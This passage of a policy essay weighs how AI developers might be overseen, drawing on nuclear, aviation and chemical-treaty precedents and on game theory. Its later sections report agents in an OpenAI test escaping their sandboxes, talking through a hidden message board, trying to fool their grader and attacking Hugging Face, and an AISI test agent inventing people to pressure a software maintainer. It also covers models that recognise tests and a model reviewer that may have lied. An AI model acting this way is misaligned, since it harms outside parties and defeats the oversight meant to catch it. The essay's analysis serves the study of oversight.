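Utilities have financial reasons to care about safety, in addition to the embarrassment. They insure their plants through a mutual company that requires INPO membership and takes INPO's grades into account when setting premiums. US law also requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute if the damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, with a maximum contribution of more than $150 million per reactor. AI developers have no such arrangement. If they did, Anthropic's shareholders would have a strong financial interest in a safety report by Anthropic's engineers on OpenAI's test environment.

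Plants did improve. James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. INPO wasn't solely responsible, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities earned more when their reactors kept running.

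The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led operators to copy the idea internationally by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989, during the Cold War. Its members now run nearly all the world's commercial reactors, including those in the United States, Russia and China, and they send teams to review one another's plants in confidence. WANO is probably the best precedent for an international partnership on AI safety, because engineers from rival powers inspect each other's plants for mistakes. However, they do not look for nuclear weapons, and WANO cannot close a reactor.

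Confidentiality denies outsiders information. INPO gave the NRC copies of its reports on condition that the NRC keep them secret, and a campaign group within Public Citizen sued to see them. In 1992 a federal appeals court sided with the NRC, partly because companies might otherwise stop sharing such information voluntarily. Public Citizen is now one of the four groups suing the AI companies.

### How far the precedents carry

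Aviation can learn from small errors because it has many of them. A pilot who enters the wrong altitude can correct it and report the mistake to NASA that evening. Until recently AI had few comparable errors, but the non-profits' complaint cites press reports that several developers were investigating first dozens and then thousands of cases in which models had acted outside human control. A good reporting scheme could use those cases. It is less clear whether they would give warning of the worst case, since a model capable of taking over may not make a series of survivable mistakes first.

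Competition is a bigger difference. When Three Mile Island melted down, most American utilities were local monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could tell a plant in Georgia how to fix its pumps without losing a customer. AI developers sell to the same customers, and some of them think the first to automate AI research may gain a lead nobody can close. A description of how a model escaped its sandbox may reveal how the company trains its models. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", mentions antitrust law as a further obstacle, since agreements between competitors to go slower generally attract legal suspicion.

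Both schemes also worked alongside a regulator with the power to enforce rules. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years without getting much change. In March 1987 the NRC found that operators had been sleeping in the control room and shut the plant. INPO's president then sent the owners a scathing letter about their management, and the chairman and president of the company soon left. Peer pressure helped bring about the change, but only after the regulator had acted. Close ties between companies and their overseers can go badly wrong even where a regulator exists, as Boeing and Fukushima showed.

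American AI developers have faced little enforcement. As of September 2026, no US law broadly required them to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Developers were unlikely to be punished anyway, so a promise not to punish companies that report honestly offers them little.

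### Does legal exposure keep developers quiet?

That began to change in August, when the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. California opened its own investigation in September and issued a subpoena on the 30th. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had started an investigation over the summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

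OpenAI kept speaking publicly during these months, which counts against the idea that fear of the law silences developers. On 26 August it published a report on the attack. Its report on the disabled monitoring came out in early October, days after California's subpoena, and its research on supervising capable models followed a month later. The company told Boone that it had also released independent reports and would keep sharing information with the Attorney General's office.

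In private, OpenAI may have been less forthcoming. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations. Even if they are true, they show that OpenAI was guarded with an investigator, as lawyers usually advise, but not that it would have told a friendlier official more.

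The gap between more than 80 incidents and 27 public ones doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI may have feared lawsuits before any arrived, or thought most of the incidents too minor to publish. But the larger number came out when OpenAI gave it to an office with subpoena powers, after years of working voluntarily with government testers. Advocates of partnership have no example from these months of a developer volunteering as much.

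Advocates of partnership plausibly predict that other companies will grow more guarded after seeing Bonta use OpenAI's own publications against it. He also quoted a warning by current and former employees about losing control of AI, so engineers elsewhere who find a similar problem may discuss it by phone to avoid leaving a record. The suit is less than three weeks old, so it is too early to know whether this is happening. Outsiders could watch for a fall in the number of incidents published by companies that have not been sued, but they will have trouble measuring how much employees have stopped writing down internally.

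The laws being used make the prediction more believable. Both the FTC and California rely partly on rules against misleading the public, and Bonta's case contrasts OpenAI's assurances about strict testing with what happened in July. A company that had promised nothing would have been harder to accuse of deception. Penalties for failing to report would have the opposite effect, and the White House has moved in that direction. According to Curi, its AI task force announced in October that companies must report and fix incidents immediately. But the task force's co-chair, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the FTC, so the same official is involved in both demanding the reports and investigating the companies that make them. American pilots faced much the same arrangement in 1975, before NASA took over.

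Under the aviation rule, Bonta could still have brought most of his case. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and told the police before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests, so he could have sued over it without relying on OpenAI's disclosures. He would have had to leave out the October report on the disabled monitors or find the same facts some other way.

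## The case for starting with trust and adding suspicion as the stakes rise

Many regulators first treat a company as a partner and help it comply. If it takes advantage of them, they treat it as a suspect and get tough. The political scientist John Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, worked out when this approach is worthwhile.

Scholz drew on two air pollution cases in California. In one district, the local agency let a company change its production process instead of installing the scrubber that the law required. Scholz estimates that this cut pollution by roughly 100 tons a year and cost about $2 million a year. In the other district, the two sides fought in court. The company eventually installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it badly, which cut pollution by 75 tons at best and probably cost more than $3 million a year.

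Both sides did better by cooperating, but each could have exploited the other. Scholz imagines a company that exaggerates its reductions and gets away with spending $1 million, and an agency that accepts a company's voluntary changes and then demands the scrubber as well. If they expected to deal with each other only once, both would be safer fighting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

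In practice the agency and the company expect to meet again, so Scholz recommends a strategy called tit for tat. The agency cooperates until the company evades the rules, punishes it in the next round, and goes back to cooperating once the company complies. Whether this works depends on how much the company cares about the next round. Scholz measures this with a weight, w, which combines how much the company prefers money now over money later with how likely it thinks another round is. In his example the company should comply if w is at least 0.5. He puts a typical corporation at about 0.8, so an agency could expect most companies to cooperate out of self-interest alone.

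Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, recommend the same strategy for companies that are not purely selfish. Braithwaite, a criminologist, had interviewed managers and watched inspections in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. He met managers who cared about both money and their patients or workers, and who could switch from one concern to the other within a meeting. Treating such people as crooks insults them and makes them less willing to do more than the law demands, but trusting them unconditionally invites them to cheat when money is short. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls in the Second World War, that 20% of companies will obey any rule, 5% will try to evade it, and the other 75% will obey if they believe the government will punish the 5%.

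Their best-known idea is the enforcement pyramid. An inspector starts with persuasion. If that fails, the agency escalates to a warning letter, then fines, prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally permanent closure. Most cases should end near the bottom, because the company can see what comes next. An agency that can only close companies has much less influence, since everyone knows it will rarely do so. Rising penalties also deal with a company that keeps negotiating because delay is cheaper than compliance, a tactic that could suit an AI developer a few months from a release.

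Inspectors and companies can become too friendly, so Ayres and Braithwaite would add a public-interest group that sees what the regulator sees, takes part in the negotiations and can sue if the regulator does nothing. Other groups could compete for its seat. In a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite says that without third parties, money will capture and corrupt regulation. One critique, *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, objects that the book underestimates the many ways interest groups exert influence, so its remedies are unlikely to work. In AI, a campaign group that knew everything the regulator knows about a model's weaknesses would also be an attractive target for spies. It would probably need security-cleared staff and a narrower right to information, which would make it more like another regulator.

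### When one violation is enough

Tit for tat suits violations that do limited harm. To see why, suppose an overseer makes the harsher threat of ending cooperation for good after the first violation. In each round, a developer gets R = 3 if both sides cooperate, P = 1 if both are hostile, and T = 5 if it cheats while the overseer still trusts it.

A developer that always complies can expect 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3 / (1 − w). One that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w / (1 − w). Compliance pays at least as well when

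3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5. The general condition is

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Suppose that one act of cheating is worth 50 instead of 5. The required weight rises to 47/49, or about 0.96. Scholz's typical corporation, with a weight of 0.8, would comply in the first case but cheat in the second. With one round a year, a developer would reach 0.96 only if it was certain of another round and valued next year's money at most 4% less than this year's.

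Forgiveness makes matters worse. Under tit for tat, a developer that cheats can regain the overseer's trust by complying for one round while the overseer is still being tough. If the developer gets nothing in that round and T = 5, it earns 5 over the two rounds by cheating first and 3 + 3w by complying in both, so complying in both is at least as good when w is at least two-thirds. With T = 50, cheating first earns it 50, compared with at most 6 for complying in both. It will therefore cheat and then comply to regain trust, however much it cares about the future.

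These calculations assume the overseer always discovers the cheating by the end of the round. If the overseer notices only half the time, and the developer keeps cheating until caught, even the harsher threat needs a weight of two-thirds when T = 5, and about 0.98 when T = 50. More frequent checks help when the gain builds up slowly, as with sales of a badly tested product, because each round of cheating is then worth less, but they do little when the whole gain arrives at once.

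A developer may also be most tempted to cheat when it cares least about its future dealings with the overseer. Scholz points out that a player who thinks a round is the last one gives the next round a weight of zero. A developer might think this way if it is close to bankruptcy, or if it expects to automate AI research within months and never need the overseer's goodwill again. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail with a profit-seeking company that the regulator meets only once. They also want regulators to be able to shut down irrational companies, which fines will not deter.

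Baldwin and Black (2008) include the same problem among the criticisms of the pyramid they collect in *Really Responsive Regulation*. When risks are potentially catastrophic, a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels instead of climbing towards them. They add that competition often influences companies more than regulators do, and that climbing back down is difficult because punishment damages the regulator's relationship with the company.

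An AI overseer that took this seriously would start at different levels for different activities. If a developer filed a report late, a phone call would be enough. If a developer wanted to train a model that might help people make pathogens, the overseer would insist on close monitoring from the first day, even if the developer had behaved perfectly for years.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels offer a scale for this. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

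| Level | Time and rough cost | Access and methods | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Auditors query several versions of a model, switch its filters on and off, run their own tests and read a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
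| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Auditors see some of the model's internals, logs, computing records and past incidents, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests | Negligence; cherry-picked results; staff ignoring policy in the areas checked | Problems in areas not checked; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Auditors have full access to models and training data, read internal safety messages, monitor continuously and review big decisions as managers make them | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised chips |
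| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams make surprise visits, test the hardware and offer rewards to informants | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Auditors trust the company less at each level. At level 1 they mostly take its word. At level 2 they want direct evidence, but they still assume that the company is not deceiving them and that the areas they check resemble the rest. At level 3 they no longer assume this, and Brundage and colleagues also want someone other than the company to pay for the audit. Level 3 auditors still have to trust their monitoring equipment, and at least one of them has to be honest and competent. Level 4 is for people who are convinced that the company would exploit any opening, and so would not rely on a level 3 audit when the stakes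 were very high. Its designers had agreements between the United States and China in mind, and they assume a cheater with plenty of money and determination.

By January 2026 auditors had tried level 1 in a few pilots. Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026. They guessed that level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, in both cases only if large investments began soon. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

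These dates complicate the case for starting with trust. The bottom of the pyramid works only if a company believes in the top, and nobody has built the top for AI. An overseer that stopped trusting a developer next month would have to invent the level 4 methods during the dispute.

The scale has another weakness if overseers move up it only in response to bad behaviour, since a skilled liar may pass the checks at levels 1 and 2 and never face stricter ones. An overseer could partly solve this by choosing some developers at random for a deeper audit, as tax authorities do. It could also tie the level to the danger of the work, so that even a developer with a good record would face strict checks on its most dangerous projects.

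### How the chemical industry came to accept inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines the two approaches. It bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint ink and can be turned into mustard gas. Enforcing the ban therefore required inspectors inside civilian factories, and chemical companies had ample opportunity to oppose it.

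Most chemical companies helped governments develop the Chemical Weapons Convention. During the 1980s the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, advised the negotiators on which chemicals to list and how to protect business secrets. Companies in several countries let governments rehearse inspections in their plants. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the association lobbied for it. Its members had money at stake, because the treaty restricts trade in some listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The association estimated that American companies could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out.

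The companies were still subject to inspection under the rules they helped write. A plant that handles enough of a chemical like thiodiglycol must declare it, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can arrive with 48 hours' notice and stay for up to four days. Plants that make common industrial chemicals such as phosgene get five days' notice and a one-day visit. Neither kind of visit implies that anyone suspects the plant. If a member country suspects a violation, it can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse.

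Companies could accept this largely because of managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to whether a sample contains a listed substance, which keeps the rest of the sample's contents secret. It may also limit inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way. Similarly, an AI developer could let an inspector confirm how much computing a training run used without reading the code.

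Governments wanted managed access as much as companies did. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but by 1991 it had backed away, after its officials considered what foreign inspectors might see at secret American sites.

Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 routine industrial inspections a year. No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection, and it is hard to tell whether that is because the threat of one deters cheating or because governments are afraid to request one. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. Because the culprit was a government, good relations with chemical companies were not much help. Similarly, an AI overseer could have the cooperation of every leading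 developer and still miss a secret military project.

### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. From 1995 to 2001 negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed.

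American drug companies had opposed routine visits. Their trade association, PhRMA, reasonably feared for its members' secrets. A biotechnology company's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe, which an inspector could carry away on a swab. Negotiators softened the rules on visits to meet such worries, which gave critics a weaker protocol to attack. When the American delegation rejected the draft, it cited the risk to confidential business information as one reason.

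The Bush administration also argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, since a weapons programme can hide in a small laboratory that looks like any other, and that visits could expose American work on defence against germ weapons. That September, The New York Times revealed some of this work, including a CIA copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory that the Pentagon had built from commercial parts. Such projects gave the government reasons of its own to keep visitors out. The administration also disliked arms control treaties in general, and in December it announced that it would withdraw from the treaty that limited missile defences.

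Europe is the best test of how much the industry mattered, because European drug companies shared many of PhRMA's worries but EU governments still supported the protocol. Practice visits in Britain had also suggested that managed access could protect companies' secrets. The industry's opposition made it politically easy for Washington to reject the protocol, but Washington would probably have rejected it anyway.

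The American drug companies also had less reason to help than the chemical companies did, because nobody was threatening their exports if the protocol failed. Governments that want AI developers to support inspections could copy the chemical treaty and penalize countries that refuse to join, for example by restricting sales of advanced chips to them. But AI resembles biology in the way that matters most to the companies, because a trained model, like a microbe, is small enough to steal and easy to copy. Developers will therefore want stricter managed access than the chemical industry needed.

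### Amodei's proposal and the law in Illinois

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for stricter oversight of AI developers in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers of AI would take, so Anthropic came to favour laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. He thinks the dangers are now clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would have to check every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

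Amodei also thinks stricter rules may be necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to look less like an aeroplane and more like nuclear material that someone could make into a weapon, but he does not want to write them yet. His position is probably the clearest example of a developer taking the mixed approach, and it goes well beyond the voluntary testing that his co-founder Jack Clark described to Congress a year earlier.

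Rules written too early may target the wrong thing, which is a reason to wait, but the arithmetic of the repeated game suggests a reason to hurry. If the first clear sign that AI has become like nuclear material is a single disastrous violation, stricter rules will come too late to prevent it. The power to control model releases also leaves a large gap, since the models that attacked Hugging Face in July had not been released.

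The law so far is lower on the scale. On 6 July Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read the material on the premises and forbid copying and note-taking, which is a domestic form of managed access.

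The Illinois audit combines some of the access of level 2 with the goals of level 1. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has published the required safety framework and followed it. The law does not require the auditor to test a model or let the state stop a release. The company chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the result. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). As with California's fines, a developer with billions at stake could treat these as a business expense.

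Other American laws are milder, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) show in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. In September California passed a law that lets the state approve AI evaluators but doesn't require developers to hire one. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five evaluators. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would go further than Illinois by requiring an assessment every six months. After the federal interventions of summer 2026, a company cannot assume that Washington will stay at the bottom of the pyramid.

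### Confidant and police officer

The most serious practical objection is that the same body cannot both receive confidential reports and enforce the rules, which is why American pilots send their safety reports to NASA and not to their regulator.

Ayres and Braithwaite found that friendly inspectors in nursing homes and coal mines learned more than stern ones, and could use what they learned to be stern later. Safety managers would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the files that proved it. But these managers were reporting someone else's failure and wanted the inspector to act on it, whereas an AI engineer who has misconfigured a test environment would be reporting her own mistake. Inspectors who regularly turned friendly conversations into prosecutions would also find people less willing to talk the following year.

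Supporters of the mixed approach answer that separate offices can do the two jobs, with a published rule for what information they share. The research office might withhold a harmless near miss from the enforcement office while telling every developer about the underlying flaw, without saying whose model had it. It would have to report, with names, any immediate danger to life and any evidence that a developer had lied in a formal declaration. Developers would know before speaking what could reach the enforcement office.

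The Illinois General Assembly has written part of such a rule. Auditors see the unredacted material, and the state's emergency agency and Attorney General get a redacted report. The company makes the redactions itself. It must describe and justify them and keep the original, but an overseer that doubted the company would want someone else to make the redactions. There is no separation for serious incidents, because a developer must report them within 72 hours to the same two offices, and the Attorney General is the only official who can sue under the law.

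A strict rule could keep important warnings from the enforcement office. Suppose the research office learns that a developer's monitoring has failed four times in a month without harming anyone. Under the rule above, it would not tell the enforcement office, and if a fifth failure caused a disaster, the public would ask why one part of the overseer had kept the warning from the other. The rule could require the research office to pass on repeated failures, but developers would then have a reason to stop reporting after the second or third failure.

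Governments make confidentiality harder for an international overseer. The US and Chinese governments would each want to know what the research office had heard about the other country's developers. If the office shared everything with both, as MIRI's draft requires its technical body to do, anything a developer told the office in confidence would also reach a rival state.

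## Do developers hide dangers or fail to see them?

A confidential research office is useful only if someone at a company has something to tell it, and an enforcement office only if someone has broken a rule. How much an overseer would gain from either depends on how developers actually fail. A company that gives no warning of a danger may have failed in any of four ways:

| Failure | Example | What an overseer can do |
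|---|---|---|
| It did not know | A model has an ability that no existing test reveals | Pay for research into better tests |
| It could have known but did not look | Logs show a model breaking rules, and nobody reads them | Require the company to look |
| It knew and delayed | Staff find a fault in March, and the company reports it in September | Set a deadline and fine latecomers |
| It knew and misled | The company reports a pass on a test that the model failed | Inspect, and punish lies severely |

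In real cases, it is hard to tell whether a company hid a danger or failed to see it, because a company is made up of thousands of people. If an engineer saw something that the head of security never heard about, whether "the company" knew depends on whom one counts. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the best-documented case so far, is hard to judge for this reason.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

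OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model has to exploit a specific flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The models worked in sandboxes, with the usual safety filters off so that OpenAI could measure their full abilities. Some of the exercises were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 exercises that none of its models had ever solved.

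The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and OpenAI let two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, another safety group, investigate on its premises. The report describes tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own exercise and supposedly cut off from the others. Agents with impossible exercises looked for a way round them and found that they could leave one another messages in an internal store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

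Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right strings without doing the exercises. They expected the grading program to check their method as well, so they spent most of their effort on fooling it. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, and METR concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the grader worked. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's grader never checked the method and the agents could have handed in their strings on the first night.

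People at OpenAI had several chances to notice what was going on. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives this sequence:

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another messages during training, then reached the internet | Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
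| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software store | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the message board and advised that the test could go on |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it crashed | Responders found the takeover, shut the store down and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody had connected the agents with an attack |
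| 16–21 July | Took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer. An alert on 19 July led it to its own agents the next day, and it went public on 21 July |

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, but some of its employees had known for more than six weeks that agents were escaping their sandboxes. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July crash were unaware of the message board and of what it meant. If so, the warning could have been lost without anyone lying. One team saw the problem in May, another decided in June that it was tolerable, and the people with the authority to stop the tests never connected the two.

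OpenAI also had the means to find out. It estimates that the monitor it now runs on agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. After the attack, the company searched millions of records it already had from training and tests. It found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more as one training run went on, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The July attack is mostly a case of a developer that could have known and did not look, but some staff did trace the June alert to the message board and let the test continue. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, which covers both possibilities.

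Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, so its account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July is independent. Hugging Face's own investigation supports the dates of the break-in. But the agreed scope excluded the events of May, OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, so the right-hand column of the table rests largely on OpenAI's word. Much of that column embarrasses the company, which makes it easier to believe. OpenAI has not said exactly who read the June alert, which would still be useful to know.

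Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI also did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. A careless prompt would have been a simple explanation for the whole affair. METR's investigators partly fill this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw.

### A government evaluator makes a similar mistake

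Two weeks later, something similar happened to a body with nothing to sell, so commercial pressure alone may not explain all this.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times on a simulated network, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of harm.

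No agent escaped this time. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as evaluators commonly did, to see what the models could do at full strength. It expected them to use the internet to download tools. The institute admits that it accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs live. The misbehaviour began on 25 July, and on 28 July a general security system detected odd traffic leaving the building's computers. AISI then stopped everything within about an hour and published its account within a month.

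AISI also could have found the danger but did not look for it. Its staff specialise in dangerous AI behaviour, they had no launch date to meet, and OpenAI had disclosed a serious incident of its own four days before the trouble started. If they could miss the danger, a developer's failure to see one is weak evidence of bad faith. AISI's failure is also a reason not to rely on a government alone to find such dangers.

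The institute could not tell at first whether the agent believed its victims were part of the exercise. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). The model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

### Why an honest assurance may be worth little

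Anthropic and Meta both disclosed within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face that their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic had four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anyone at Anthropic who had vouched for those tests would have been sincerely mistaken.

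Anthropic then scanned its old transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. So a company can search its past on a large scale when it wants to, but the search is only as reliable as the model reading the transcripts. METR had the same difficulty at OpenAI, where the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. METR's team noticed that Sol was too charitable towards the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied.

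A harder problem is that models increasingly suspect it when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each test, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest rate of misbehavior that the results leave reasonably plausible. A developer with 1,000 clean tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that its model misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time in situations like those it tested.

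If the model suspected a test in 960 of the 1,000, and always behaves when it suspects one, only the other 40 tests are evidence of how it will act in use. With no failures in those 40, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/40, or 7.5%, which is 25 times the bound from all 1,000 tests.

In the worst case, a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. But a model that considers whether it is in a test may not conclude that it is, and may act the same way regardless. Developers usually can't tell which of these is happening. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of Anthropic's scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The model may have behaved better, or it may partly have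 become better at spotting tests. Anthropic says the model's suspicions that it is being tested make its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Reading a model's reasoning is one way to tell whether developers are hiding dangers or failing to see them, but it may be getting less reliable. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers have warned that the company's Astra model is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

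### The record on promises

Honest ignorance can't explain every failure to disclose, because a developer knows which tests it has run and whether it has published them, even if it doesn't know what its model will do next month.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani checked 16 companies against eight promises they had made to the Biden administration, starting in July 2023. The promises included testing models before release, reporting on their abilities and limits, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The researchers used a detailed scoring sheet based on the promises and gave credit for conduct the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average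 was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Those zeros show only that the companies had published no evidence that counted. A company may guard its model weights well and have good reasons not to disclose how. Several of the promises were also too vague to score with much confidence, and some suited companies that train their own large models better than those that mainly sell chips or software. The study measures openness rather than safety, and OpenAI, which had the best score in 2025, lost control of its agents in 2026.

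Late safety reports are better evidence that developers withhold what they know, because the company plainly has something to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised the White House one for every significant new model. Google told Maxwell Zeff for his TechCrunch article *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. It published a report about three weeks after the release. Google therefore knew its results and delayed publishing them. Nobody has shown that the results were bad, and the delay was short, but people were using the model throughout.

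Proven falsehoods are rarer. In *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft's spokesman denied that the trial had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft looked again and confirmed that the trial had used one and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. The denial was false, but the spokesman may well have believed it, since a large company can mislead the public because its press office asked the wrong department.

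None of these cases is as clear as Volkswagen's. On the public record, AI developers look more careless and slow than deceitful, but that record is biased in their favour because it omits successful lies. When a carelessly run test attacks another company, the victim notices, as Hugging Face did, whereas a successful lie about an internal test leaves no victim to complain. An overseer should probably conclude that developers often fail to look for dangers, and that how often they lie is unknown.

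### Why penalties can reward not looking

Penalties can deter only a manager who knows about a violation. If she hasn't noticed it, she has no decision to make about it, so a larger penalty has no effect.

It can also make matters worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious fault. Searching for it costs $20 million, and a company that finds it must report it and postpone the launch, at a cost of $500 million. On average, looking costs

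$20 million + 10% × $500 million = $70 million.

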